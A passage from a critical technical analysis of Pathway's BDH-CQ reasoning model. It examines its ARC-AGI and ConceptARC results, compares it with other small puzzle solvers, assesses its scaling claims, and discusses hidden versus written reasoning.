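Many ARC tasks combine two operations, such as turning a shape and then moving it. Engdahl and colleagues placed a three-by-three pattern of coloured cells in the top left corner of a grid and asked the model to make one change to it, either in place or while also moving it to a marked position. When the model only had to move the pattern, all 72 outputs were correct.

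| Change to the pattern | Alone | Combined with a move |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Reflection | 72 of 72 | 47 of 72 |
| Swap of two colours | 26 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

The model mostly could not do the swap even when the pattern stayed where it was, so the zero is not clean evidence of a problem with composition. A model that can't do the swap alone will also fail when the swap is combined with another step. A critic on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Engdahl and colleagues disagrees, calling the zero a "catastrophic failure" of composition and a clean finding.

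The 72 outputs come from three sets of patterns, with 24 outputs each. In the original set, the colours always formed the same layout, while in the other two the layout varied. On each of the varied sets, the model managed the swap alone only once in 24 attempts, so its zeros on the combined task are not evidence about its ability to combine. On the original set, it got all 24 swaps right but still scored zero on the combined task. That seems to be a real failure to combine, unless the model had never learned the swap itself. Engdahl and colleagues found that the fixed layout made the swap much easier to infer, so the model may have relied on some regularity of the layout that no longer helped once the pattern moved.

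The reflection tests give better evidence. The model reflected every pattern correctly and moved every pattern correctly, but it got 25 of 72 outputs wrong when it had to do both. Its success also varied sharply with the arrangement of the colours, which shouldn't matter to a solver that has learned reflecting and moving as separate, general operations. But it made no errors when it combined rotation with the move, and in another experiment it carried out four horizontal or vertical operations in sequence on 38 of 40 puzzles. So the model can combine operations, but not every pair, and the paper gives no rule for predicting which.

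The model's trouble with swaps is also odd because it got 96 colour codes right, and a swap is itself a small colour code. However, it had to apply the codes to sequences and the swaps to a pattern in the corner of a larger grid. An ability it shows in one format may therefore be missing in another.

Neural networks often struggle to combine what they have learned separately. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes a model that learned over 99% of its 1,260 training examples but got none of 20 test examples right, even though its training had included every part of the test operations. BDH-CQ's perfect score on rotating and moving compares well with this, but the combination may not have been new to it, because its undisclosed training puzzles may include many shapes that turn and move at once.

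### Choosing a rule and following dependencies

In the paper's appendix, Engdahl and colleagues report further experiments with puzzles on grids of 12 by 12 cells, each with three demonstrations and one test input. A program generated 40 puzzles for each version from a hand-written design. These were the largest drops:

| What the puzzle requires | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule indicated by a marker in the corner | One rule, whatever the marker: 40 of 40 | Two rules to choose between: 68 of 120 |
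| Move an object down by a distance that the number of markers indicates | Number appears in the demonstrations: 12 of 40 | Number does not appear: 0 of 120 |
| Merge panels into one | Two panels in opposite corners: 26 of 40 | Three panels: 1 of 40 |
| Place objects that rest on one another | One object resting on another: 32 of 40 | A chain of eight: 11 of 40 |

The first result, a fall from 100% to 56.7%, is worse than it looks. In the appendix, a puzzle generally counts as solved if either of two answers is correct. If that holds here, a system that could carry out both rules but had no idea which one applied could submit one answer for each and score 100%. BDH-CQ therefore either failed to carry out one of the rules or did not use its second answer to cover the alternative. Part of the difficulty may be that three demonstrations have to cover two rules, so at least one rule appears only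 once. (Engdahl and colleagues had to rerun this experiment because their first generator sometimes left a required rule out of the demonstrations altogether.)

In the second experiment, a person who saw that one marker meant one step down and three markers meant three would expect two markers to mean two. BDH-CQ did not make this inference. It failed on all 40 puzzles with a number between those in the demonstrations and on all 80 with a number outside their range. This suggests that it treated each number as a separate case to look up and did not find the relation between number and distance. The model solved only 30% of the puzzles even when the number had appeared in the demonstrations, but at that success rate, 120 failures in a row would be practically impossible.

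Extending a line also required the model to go farther than in any demonstration, but the edge of the grid marked where to stop. In this task, the model had to work out the distance from a count.

Merging panels is similar to task 0520fde7, the puzzle with the grey column, except that a cell counts if it is filled in any panel rather than in all of them. Placing two panels directly against each other, instead of in opposite corners, reduced the score from 26 to 3 out of 40. The model may have trouble telling where one panel ends and the next begins, but the experiment did not test this separately.

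In the last experiment, the score fell from 80% with one object to 67.5% with a stack of three, 52.5% with five and 27.5% with eight. In a stack, each object's final position depends on the position of the one below it. The model made no errors in 40 puzzles with three objects that moved independently, so having several objects is not a problem in itself. But the stacks of five and eight contain more objects than those puzzles did, and some of the decline could come from the larger number. Counting does not seem to be the obstacle, since the model solved 34 of 40 puzzles with 10 to 12 objects to count, compared with 36 of 40 with one to three.

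Each of these results comes from one puzzle design. Drawing the marker or the panels differently might change the numbers a lot, as changing the layout did in the colour-swap experiment.

### ConceptARC and partly solved tasks

ConceptARC covers a wider range of puzzles, with ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "order". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) gives each task three test inputs because a solver can get one right without using the intended rule. BDH-CQ produced the correct grid for 374 of the 480 test inputs (78%), but solved all three inputs on only 95 of the 160 tasks (59%).

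ConceptARC was also in the training data, so the model had practised on these tasks unless Pathway held them back. BDH-CQ's first answers were right for 69% of the grids. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports 73% for people on the same grids and 77% for OpenAI's o3 at medium effort. These scores don't show that BDH-CQ is nearly as good as people at such puzzles, because the people hadn't practised on them.

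Mondorf and colleagues provide some idea of how much familiarity could matter. They created 1,600 new tasks for the same 16 concepts and judged them no harder than the old ones. Eight language models averaged 54% on the original grids and 31% on the new ones. The original tasks have been online since 2023, and the researchers suspect that some of the models had seen them in training. Differences in format may explain part of the gap, particularly for counting, where the new tasks show the result in a less familiar way. The researchers did not test BDH-CQ, but running it on the new set would be an easy and useful check.

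Familiarity makes the failures more informative than the successes, because practice should have made these tasks easier. The results vary widely by concept:

| Concept | BDH-CQ: tasks solved, of 10 | BDH-CQ: grids correct, two answers | People: grids correct, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled and not filled | 9 | 97% | 96% |
| Top and bottom (2D) | 9 | 93% | 95% |
| Count | 6 | 83% | 88% |
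| Same and different | 4 | 73% | 88% |
| Inside and outside | 4 | 67% | 91% |
| Copy | 2 | 67% | 94% |
| Order | 2 | 40% | 83% |

Ten tasks per concept are too few for an exact ranking. A difference between 4 and 6 out of 10 could easily be chance, but the difference between the best and worst concepts is probably real. Engdahl and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 59.6% to 98.2% for 9 out of 10, and 5.7% to 51.0% for 2 out of 10. These ranges do not overlap, although the paper says they "overlap broadly".

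Order is hard for other solvers too. People did worst on it, and on the new tasks it was among the worst concepts for every model that Mondorf and colleagues tested. BDH-CQ's difficulty with copying is more unusual. People find copying easy, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, got 86% of the original copying grids right with a single answer. BDH-CQ itself scored 48 out of 48 on copying in the controlled experiment, but that experiment used one simple kind of copying, with grey markers to show where each copy belonged. The ConceptARC tasks vary what to copy and how to tell where it goes.

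In most of the copying tasks that BDH-CQ failed, it still got two of the three grids right. Across all concepts, it partly solved 52 of the 160 tasks. There would be no partly solved tasks if the model either found a task's rule and applied it without error or failed every grid, and about 82 if each grid had an independent 78% chance of being solved.

| Grids correct, of three | Tasks, if the model either had the rule or did not | Tasks, if each grid were a separate gamble | BDH-CQ |
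|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 2 | 13 |
| One | 0 | 18 | 15 |
| Two | 0 | 64 | 37 |
| All three | 125 | 76 | 95 |

BDH-CQ falls between the two. Its successes cluster by task, as expected if it often finds something like the rule, but differences in difficulty between tasks would also produce some clustering. The partial successes could come from a correct rule that the model applied badly on one grid, or from a wrong rule that happens to give the right answer on some grids.

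Wrong rules of this kind are common in other models. Beger and colleagues asked three language models to state their rules along with their answers. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numbers, instead chose the second smallest of the numbers that occurred least often, and still got the correct answer. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people (although the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the people's rules). BDH-CQ returns only grids, so researchers cannot ask it for its rules and have to infer them from how it responds to altered puzzles.

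Models that write out their reasoning, rather than reasoning in a hidden state, can also be inconsistent. Qwen3.5-27B, which writes out its reasoning, solved at least one of the ten test inputs on 93% of the new tasks, but all ten on only 23%. People may be inconsistent too, but Moskvichev and colleagues showed each participant only one input per task, so their study couldn't measure how often.

### Why the ranking of operations is unreliable

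The appendix also has a table that seems to answer directly what BDH-CQ is good at. It divides 1,131 puzzles into 16 types of operation, with solve rates from 68.6% for flood fill (filling an enclosed area with colour) to 2.9% for gravity, in which objects fall and stack up. The differences are far too large to be chance. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote all of these puzzles from prompts that named the operation, and the scores depend heavily on how it did so. For several operations, Engdahl and colleagues also had puzzles from hand-written designs:

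| Operation | Puzzles by GPT-5.6 | Hand-written designs |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity and stacking | 2.9% | 80 to 100% |
| Counting objects | 18.6% | 85 to 95% |
| Rotation | 25.3% | 100% |
| Reflection | 16.7% | 100% |
| Overlaying touching panels | 10.4% | 7.5% |

The rotation and reflection scores in the last column come from the experiment with three-by-three patterns. Only the panels are hard in both versions, so they are the most credible weakness in the table. The low scores on the other tasks are misleading by themselves. Someone who saw only the 2.9% would conclude that BDH-CQ can't make objects fall, but it can do so nearly every time if the puzzle is simple enough.

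GPT-5.6 may have written more complicated scenes, so its puzzles aren't necessarily all defective. The hand-written chains show that BDH-CQ's score on stacked objects can fall from 80% to 27.5% even when the operation stays the same. But Engdahl and colleagues found at least one GPT-5.6 puzzle whose official answer contradicts its own demonstrations, and they don't know how many others are faulty. When language models labelled 659 of the puzzles by operation, they agreed with the requested label only 83% of the time, partly because some of the categories overlap. The operations don't reliably rank in the same order of difficulty on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

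### What the wrong answers look like

BDH-CQ failed 282 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. In about 90% of these failures, its answer grid was the right size, and in 78% it used the right set of colours. Where the size was right, the typical answer had 8.3% of its cells wrong. On the 400 generated tasks meant to resemble the public set, the typical error was 4%.

Engdahl and colleagues consider the low error rates on failed tasks consistent with substantial partial success. But these rates mean little without knowing how well the unaltered input would score on the same tasks, which the paper doesn't report. In many ARC tasks the output differs from the input in only a few cells, so returning the input unaltered would get most of the grid right. If the rule changes 16 cells in a 20-by-20 grid, for example, the error would be just 4%. BDH-CQ returned the input unaltered in 4.6% of its failures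 on the public tasks and 8.4% on the generated ones. It changed too few of the necessary cells in 7.8% and 15.5% of failures, respectively, though these figures may include some of the cases where it returned the input unaltered.

The final grids also don't show where the model went wrong. If the rule is to recolour every square and the model recolours only the large ones, it may have inferred the right rule but stopped early, or inferred a rule about large squares and applied it correctly.

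### Beyond coloured grids

All of these experiments use coloured grids. Pathway lists language, mathematics and the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 as future work, and has published no BDH-CQ scores for any of them. Its web page suggests that the approach might eventually handle planning a trip across several countries. If a flight were cancelled, the system would have to work out which bookings depended on it and rebuild the plan without changing the others. The most similar grid puzzles are those with chains of objects resting on one another and those that require a choice between two rules. The current model does poorly on both kinds, among others, so to plan trips it would have to improve at this sort of reasoning as well as learn to read.

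## Does the result show that architecture matters as much as scale?

In Pathway's press release, Stamirowska and Kaiser both credit the result to architecture. Stamirowska says that "the bottleneck was never intelligence. It was design." Kaiser says Pathway has shown that "model architecture, not just scale, can drive the next leap in AI reasoning". Stamirowska gave a reason to expect this in a September interview with Lorica, saying that Transformers are naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience, and that chain-of-thought reasoning is essentially glued on top of them.

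Kaiser's statement is about what architecture can do, so one good example could support it. The claim that architecture matters as much as scale is harder to support because it compares the sizes of two effects. One way to compare them is to find how much larger a Transformer would have to be to match BDH-CQ. Suppose a 150-million-parameter Transformer, trained on the same puzzles with the same computing power, solved 15% of the tasks, and a Transformer needed 1.5 billion parameters to match BDH-CQ's 29.5%. Changing the architecture would then have the same effect as a tenfold increase in size. If the small Transformer solved 28%, changing the architecture would have very little effect.

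Engdahl and colleagues did not train a Transformer of any size for comparison. They also did not test versions of BDH-CQ with parts removed, which could have shown what each part contributes.

### The missing comparisons

Comparing BDH-CQ with the commercial models on ARC Prize's chart does not replace a comparison with a matched Transformer. Luna (Low) differs from BDH-CQ in architecture, training data, purpose and the way Pathway and ARC Prize calculate its cost. Pathway's earlier comparison of BDH with a GPT-2-style Transformer was fairer, but it measured how well the models predict parliamentary transcripts.

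A fair test would compare BDH-CQ with two Transformers: an ordinary one, and one that runs the same layers repeatedly, as BDH-CQ does when it revises its workspace. With only the ordinary one, nobody could tell whether a difference in score came from BDH's layers or from the repetition. Both Transformers would need to train on Pathway's private puzzles and use the same system as BDH-CQ for altering puzzles and ranking answers.

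Tests with parts removed, which researchers call ablations, would answer narrower questions:

| Change to BDH-CQ | What a large fall in the score would indicate |
|---|---|
| Train and run it with a single revision of the workspace | Repeated computation in the hidden state helps |
| Replace the recurrent memory with ordinary attention | BDH's kind of memory helps |
| Make one attempt at each unaltered puzzle | Much of the score comes from combining several attempts |
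| Train it without Pathway's private puzzles | Much of the score comes from the data |

The critic on the Hugging Face page for Engdahl and colleagues' paper asks for several of these tests, and for comparisons with a Transformer and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, at 150 million parameters. The paper's experiment with three effort levels comes closest to the first test in the table. It is evidence that repeated computation helps, but not that BDH in particular does, because a Transformer can also revise a hidden state.

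The training data could matter a great deal. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) team told ARC Prize that it had compared two ways of specifying which rule a network should apply. Giving the network demonstrations, as Pathway does with BDH-CQ, worked well on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but giving each puzzle a learned identifier worked significantly better on the small official collection. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison. If the HRM team is right, BDH-CQ may be able to learn from demonstrations largely because Pathway trained it on so many puzzles, and a different network might learn to do the same from the same data.

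### Other small solvers

Without a matched Transformer to compare with, the next best evidence comes from other small networks that solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Several score higher than BDH-CQ, and most are Transformers or close relatives.

*LoopViT* (Shu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats each puzzle as an image and runs a small Transformer over it repeatedly. The paper compares this model with VARC, a vision Transformer that makes a single pass. CompressARC trains a new network on each puzzle, with no other data.

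Mithil Vakde, who publishes as mvakde, has trained two plain Transformers from scratch at very low cost. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes the first, which has four layers and trained for two hours on one A100, an older data-centre chip. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes the second, which has eight layers and trained for an hour and a half on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers.

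| Solver | Parameters | Score | Reported cost | Trains on the scored tasks' demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | $0.0007 per task, without training | No |
| HRM | 27 million | 41% (32% on semi-private tasks) | $1.48 per task, with training | Yes |
| Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) | 7 million, plus puzzle identifiers | 44.6% | $1.76 per task, with training | Yes |
| CompressARC | A separate network for each puzzle | About 20 to 34% | Not given | Yes |
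| VARC | 18 million | 54.5% | Not given | Yes |
| LoopViT, small | 3.8 million | 60.1% | Not given | Yes |
| LoopViT, large | 18 million | 65.8% | Not given | Yes |
| mvakde's first model | 28 million | 27.5% | $2 in total, with training | Yes |
| mvakde's second model | Not given | 44% | $0.67 in total, with training | Yes |

The range for CompressARC comes from ARC Prize, whose analysis of HRM gives CompressARC's score as 21%. The TRM score comes from Shu and colleagues, and its cost is an ARC Prize figure cited in the BDH-CQ paper. The scores are from the public tasks, except for HRM's 32% and possibly the CompressARC range. HRM, another small network built for these puzzles, scored 78% as high on the semi-private tasks as on the public ones. The same proportional drop would take BDH-CQ from 29.5% to about 23%.

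The parameter counts don't support the idea that BDH-CQ's design lets it do more with fewer parameters. It has eight times as many parameters as the large LoopViT and scores less than half as high. However, TRM's count of 7 million leaves out the table that stores an identifier for every version of every puzzle. mvakde estimates that TRM trains over 300 million parameters with this table included, which would make it twice the size of BDH-CQ.

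A loop also reduces the number of parameters a model needs, but not the amount of arithmetic. With its maximum of 20 to 28 passes, the small LoopViT does about as much arithmetic as a single pass through a model with 76 to 106 million parameters. The same applies to BDH-CQ, which takes 0.85 seconds on an H200, enough time for hundreds of passes.

### Sixty-seven cents for 400 tasks

The costs in the table cover different things. mvakde confirms that the 67 cents pays for training the model from scratch and then running it on all the tasks. Dividing both of his totals by the 400 public tasks gives

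```
First model     $2.00 / 400  =  $0.0050 per task
Second model    $0.67 / 400  =  $0.0017 per task
```

BDH-CQ's $0.0007 per task is lower but excludes training. At that rate, running it on the 400 tasks costs $0.28. At the higher rate that Engdahl and colleagues report elsewhere in their paper, $0.00265 per task, it would cost $1.06, more than mvakde spent on training and running the second model. The second model solved about 176 tasks to BDH-CQ's 118, so if ARC Prize's chart included it, BDH-CQ would stay on the cost-accuracy frontier at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

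The 67 cents, like Pathway's figure, depends on cheap hardware. It works out to about 45 cents an hour for the graphics card, a price from an online marketplace.

Pathway has a good reply, because the solvers that score higher than BDH-CQ all train on the demonstrations of the tasks they will face, and BDH-CQ does not. Engdahl and colleagues make this point about HRM and TRM, whose high costs they attribute to this extra training. (They cite neither LoopViT nor mvakde's models.) Learning with fixed parameters is harder, and it is useful when a customer has only one new puzzle. The second of mvakde's models would need more training first, and repeating the whole run would cost 67 cents.

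Critics raised the same objection with mvakde, who accepted part of it. Dividing the total cost by 400 spreads one training run over tasks that the model learned together, so he now reports only the total and compares it only with solvers that train in a similar way. He also tried training on each task separately, as CompressARC does, and the score fell to 20%. That is below BDH-CQ's 29.5%, but the comparison is uneven because each of his networks trained on only one puzzle, while BDH-CQ trained on a large collection.

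A solver of this kind doesn't have to be trained from scratch each time. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) first trained TRM on public puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark for 48 hours on four H100 chips. He then adapted it to unseen puzzles in 12,500 training steps, compared with more than 700,000 for the original training. The adapted model solved 6.67% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Before the adaptation, it had solved 10% of the public ones.

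One of McGovern's other experiments supports Pathway's case. He froze TRM's main network and trained only the identifiers for the new puzzles, so the network had to solve them with the operations it already had. TRM scored close to zero. BDH-CQ also uses a fixed network, and it solves more than a quarter of the tasks in an easier benchmark. TRM's training never prepared it to work this way, so the contrast may reflect training more than architecture. Still, it suggests BDH-CQ has an ability TRM lacks.

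There is less support for Stamirowska's remark to Lorica that Transformers are ill-suited to learning from experience, since plain ones learn ARC puzzles with so little compute. They do it by changing their parameters, which isn't the kind of learning she has in mind, but it produces better scores. To show that BDH is better at learning without such changes, Pathway would have to compare it with a Transformer that reads the demonstrations and keeps its parameters fixed.

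### The ablation of HRM

Like BDH-CQ, the 2025 model HRM was small, took inspiration from the brain, and attracted a lot of attention for its score. Its two modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, repeatedly update a shared hidden state. The HRM paper credited this hierarchy for the model's success. An outer loop around the modules feeds the model's output back in so that it can improve its answer.

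ARC Prize tested this explanation by replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and keeping the rest of the system. The Transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned its settings. With only one pass through the outer loop, the two scored about the same. HRM also uses more computation than a Transformer with the same number of parameters, which may explain part of the gap.

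The outer loop mattered much more. Letting the model refine its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Much of the benefit came from training with the loop. When ARC Prize allowed only one pass at test time, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

Training on the scored tasks mattered too. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation tasks, without any other puzzles, its score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's score therefore came from training on the demonstrations for the tasks it was tested on.

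BDH-CQ could turn out differently from HRM, since Pathway says it was not trained on the scored tasks. But like HRM, it has a brain-inspired network, a loop and a training set full of altered puzzles. It also has a procedure for choosing among candidate answers. Before ARC Prize tested HRM, the model's hierarchy seemed as good an explanation for its score as BDH does now for BDH-CQ's.

Given the finding about training, the 8.5-point difference between LOW and HIGH in Pathway's effort experiment could understate what the loop contributes. Engdahl and colleagues used one model that had trained at varying levels of effort, so even at LOW it may have benefited from training at the higher levels.

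Engdahl and colleagues mention a related case, Coconut, a Transformer that feeds its hidden state back in as its next input instead of writing a token. It learned to do this in stages that gradually replaced written reasoning. On logic problems, control versions with the same staged training recovered much of the improvement, so the training accounted for a good part of it.

### Which design choices matter

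ARC Prize's results count against HRM's hierarchy but in favour of its loop, which is also part of the architecture. Shu and colleagues make a more direct case for looping. Their small LoopViT scored 60.1%, compared with 54.5% for VARC, which has almost five times as many parameters and no loop. When they varied the number of passes and the number of layers separately, extra passes helped most in the networks with the fewest layers.

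They also changed the layers by adding a small filter that combines each cell with its neighbours, which suits puzzles in which colours spread or shapes grow. This layer beat a plain Transformer layer at every depth they tried. Letting the model stop once its confidence in every cell is close to 100% gave a higher score than a fixed six passes, with less computation on average.

This is good evidence that architecture matters for ARC puzzles, because the researchers changed one feature at a time. Pathway could run the same kind of experiment on BDH-CQ.

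mvakde doubts that loops are essential, since his second model matches TRM without one. In his view, the only confirmed benefit of a loop is that a chip can do more computation without moving more data in and out of memory. His own ablations point to how a network represents a puzzle. The model labels each cell with its row, its column and whether it belongs to the input or the output, so that cells in the same position in the two grids have matching labels. When he numbered the cells in a single sequence instead, the score fell from 44% to 24%. It fell by the same amount when he removed the identifier that tells the model which demonstrations belong to the same puzzle.

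A better way of numbering cells made a 20-point difference, far more than the drop from replacing HRM's hierarchy with a Transformer. A similarly small feature could also account for much of BDH-CQ's score, but outsiders can't check because Pathway keeps the details secret.

### Scaling to 600 billion parameters

Pathway also claims that its architecture works at large scale. Engdahl and colleagues write that "early experiments confirm Transformer-like scaling laws" from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, and that the models keep BDH-CQ's latent reasoning abilities. The press release repeats this. Models in that range would be from nearly seven to 4,000 times the size of the one Pathway tested on ARC.

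A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as the model grows. A common form is

```
L(N)  =  E + A / N^α
```

*N* is the number of parameters and *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became. *A* sets how much avoidable loss a model of a given size has, and *α* sets how fast that loss shrinks as the model grows. If *α* is 0.3, for example, making the model ten times larger halves the avoidable loss.

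The formula can express an architecture's advantage as a difference in size. If BDH and a Transformer had the same *E* and the same *α* of 0.3, but BDH's *A* was half as large, BDH would match a Transformer with about ten times as many parameters. If *A* were also the same, BDH would have no advantage at any size.

"Transformer-like" suggests that *α* is similar for the two architectures, but it gives no information about *A*. So even if the statement is true, it means only that BDH benefits from size about as much as a Transformer does. That would be important for Pathway, since many alternatives to the Transformer look good only when they are small, but it would not be evidence that architecture can replace scale.

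The paper doesn't include any data for the statement. It has no loss measurements, no list of model sizes or training lengths, and no test of latent reasoning in a larger model. Elsewhere, Engdahl and colleagues treat the matter as open, saying that larger models and longer training "will test" whether BDH's favourable scaling carries over to latent reasoning. The critic on Hugging Face recommends that they either publish the data or call the claim a hypothesis, which seems fair.

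A rough calculation also suggests that Pathway is unlikely to have fully trained a 600-billion-parameter model. The calculation uses two common rules of thumb, that training takes about 20 tokens of text per parameter and about six operations per parameter for each token.

```
Training text     20 × 600 billion               =  12 trillion tokens
Arithmetic        6 × (6 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10¹³)  ≈  4 × 10²⁵ operations
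Time on H200s     at full speed                  ≈  12 million chip-hours
Cost              at $3 an hour                  ≈  $36 million
```

That is more than the $30 million in total seed funding that Pathway has announced, and chips rarely run at full speed during training. The published BDH would need several times more arithmetic, because it uses the same parameters again in every layer. Pathway could still have run short experiments at this size, or used only some of the parameters for each token. Short runs can be enough to estimate a scaling law, but they are weaker evidence that the finished model would reason well.

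### Pathway's results since August

A result from a larger model or on a different kind of problem would best support these claims. Pathway does not appear to have published a BDH-CQ score on ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3, mathematics or language by early December 2026.

In its 8 September article, AWS reports only the ARC-AGI-1 result, giving it as 29.2%. This is the third version of the figure, after 29.4% and 29.5%. AWS also says the approach can make applications such as investigating cyberattacks cheaper and more reliable, but reports no test of any such application.

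One language result comes from Sacra, which researches private companies. It credits the 150-million-parameter BDH-CQ with 95% on BABILong at a length of 32,000 tokens. BABILong hides a few facts in a long text and asks questions that require combining them. A high score would be interesting because a memory of fixed size could easily lose those facts. But Sacra gives no date, training details or comparison with another model. It also credits BDH-CQ with the 97.4% on Sudoku Extreme that Pathway announced in March for a model it called BDH, so the BABILong figure may also belong to a different model.

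HRM, a competing recurrent design, has already moved from puzzles to language. Engdahl and colleagues cite HRM-Text, a one-billion-parameter language model based on HRM, and describe its results in reading, mathematics and general knowledge as strong. This supports the idea that recurrent designs can be useful outside puzzles, but BDH-CQ still lacks this kind of evidence.

### Progress without a new architecture

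Algorithmic progress means getting a better result from the same computing power by any method, including better training procedures, better data, more efficient code and new architectures. Evidence that algorithms matter is therefore not necessarily evidence for replacing the Transformer.

For example, mvakde's second model scored 44%, up from 27.5% for his first, while the total cost fell by two thirds. Both models are Transformers. mvakde credits the higher score mainly to more varied and better shuffled data, modern versions of the Transformer's standard components, and a network with eight layers instead of four. He attributes the lower cost to a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), fewer altered copies of each puzzle and faster code for attention. Even in this small project, data, design and scale all contributed to the improvement.

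Small specialised networks have not kept up with large general models on harder puzzles, even when they train on the demonstrations. The large LoopViT trails the best general models by about 33 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by over 80 on ARC-AGI-2, where it scores 14.2% and GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%. TRM and mvakde's second model score even lower on ARC-AGI-2, at 7.8% and 7%, and ARC Prize measured HRM at 2% on the semi-private tasks.

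Size alone doesn't explain the large models' success, however. According to mvakde, large models without reasoning training still score in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. He thinks the others improved through later training, probably on many artificial ARC-like puzzles. Chollet and colleagues reached the related conclusion that the reasoning of 2025's models was limited by the knowledge their training had covered.

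Neither account supports Pathway's statement that "brute-force scaling" has hit a wall. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI news site Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon and describes the opposing view as a hunch.

Pathway is relying on scale as well as architecture. Stamirowska told XYZ that the model's low cost leaves "enormous cost headroom for scaling". In its funding announcement, Pathway says it will spend most of the new money on computing capacity, including NVIDIA's GB300 chips.

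## What is gained and lost when reasoning is not written down

BDH-CQ is one of many recent models that do some or all of their reasoning in a hidden state. Most of the others are Transformers, and their developers have generally published more about them than Pathway has about BDH-CQ, so these models give a better idea of what hidden reasoning is good for. Some also handle language, where unwritten reasoning could have more serious consequences than it does on coloured grids.

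### The limits of one token at a time

A written chain of thought can carry only a little information from one step to the next. Suppose a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 and has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 16 bits:

```
One token           log₂ 128,000    ≈      17 bits
The hidden state    2,048 × 16      =  32,768 bits
```

The comparison exaggerates the loss. Much of the state's capacity may go unused, and attention lets a Transformer reuse what it computed for earlier tokens. But this information only moves up through the layers. In a 32-layer model, layers 11 and above can use what layer 10 computed for an earlier token. What layer 32 computed can get back to layer 1 only through the token the model writes. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for 32 layers therefore has to pass through the text.

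Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by feeding its hidden state back in as input. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) describes how models of this kind work. A marker after the prompt starts the hidden reasoning, and the final layer's state then returns to the bottom layer for several rounds. A closing marker switches the model back to writing text for its answer.

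### Searching a graph

A hidden state can also keep several possibilities open at once. Engdahl and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues (2025) about finding out which points in a network can be reached by following arrows. Here is a small example:

```
A → B → D
A → C → E → F
G → D
```

The question is whether F or G can be reached from A. A model that follows one path at a time might write A, B, D, find no way onward, return to A and write C, E, F. A hidden state could instead mark every point reached so far and, at each update, add all the points one arrow further on:

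```
             A  B  C  D  E  F  G
Start        1  0  0  0  0  0  0
Update 1     1  1  1  0  0  0  0
Update 2     1  1  1  1  1  0  0
Update 3     1  1  1  1  1  1  0
```

After three updates, the state includes F but not G. The model did not have to choose between B and C, so it never had to backtrack.

A written chain can also keep several possibilities open by listing them, but each takes at least one token. If every point had two arrows leading to new points, listing all the points reached in ten steps would take 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 names, while the hidden state would need ten updates.

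In practice, the model represents each point by a list of numbers and adds the lists together in its hidden state, so too many points will blur into one another, as the colours did in the linear attention example. Zhu and colleagues' construction shows that a model can search this way, but training may not produce one that does.

### Repeating the layers

Coconut adds a hidden step where a token would have gone. Recurrent-depth and looped models instead send each token through some of their layers several times before writing the next one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its results improved when it repeated its central block more often, especially in mathematics and coding. It needed no special training data, whereas Coconut depended on staged training.

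The number of layers that a token passes through is the effective depth:

```
effective depth  =  layers used once  +  loops × layers in the loop
```

Each pass starts from the result of the one before, so the model can't run them at the same time.

Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking While Listening*, tested whether the repetition itself helps. Their model resembles BDH-CQ in outline. It keeps a hidden state of fixed size and updates it several times after each new observation. It saw a maze through a moving window of seven cells by seven and had to work out the shortest route. The researchers trained it on mazes of 19 by 19 cells and tested it on mazes of 39 by 39:

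| Network | Correct routes in the larger mazes |
|---|---|
| One layer, used once | 31% |
| The same layer, used 5 times | 61% |
| The same layer, used 8 times | 67% |
| The same layer, used 16 times | 67% |
| Five different layers, each used once | 51% |
| Ten different layers, each used once | 45% |

These are averages over only three training runs, and the results for one pass varied widely. Still, five passes through one layer did better than five separate layers, even though the separate layers have more parameters. A rule that a network must reuse at every step may carry over better to a larger maze.

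More loops can also do harm. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later passes overwrite correct intermediate results and sometimes undo a finished solution. Results lost this way are hard to recover. A written chain can contain just as many mistakes, but its correct earlier steps stay in the text. The paper's remedy is to add a running summary of earlier states and a learned rule for how much of each update to accept. With this change, a 7-million-parameter model solved 97.9% of Sudoku Extreme, slightly more than the 97.4% Pathway announced for BDH, and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps.

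### Where written steps do better

Writing out the steps also has computational advantages. Engdahl and colleagues cite Xu and Sato (2026), who found that hidden reasoning can take advantage of steps that run in parallel, while written reasoning is suited to sampling and approximate counting.

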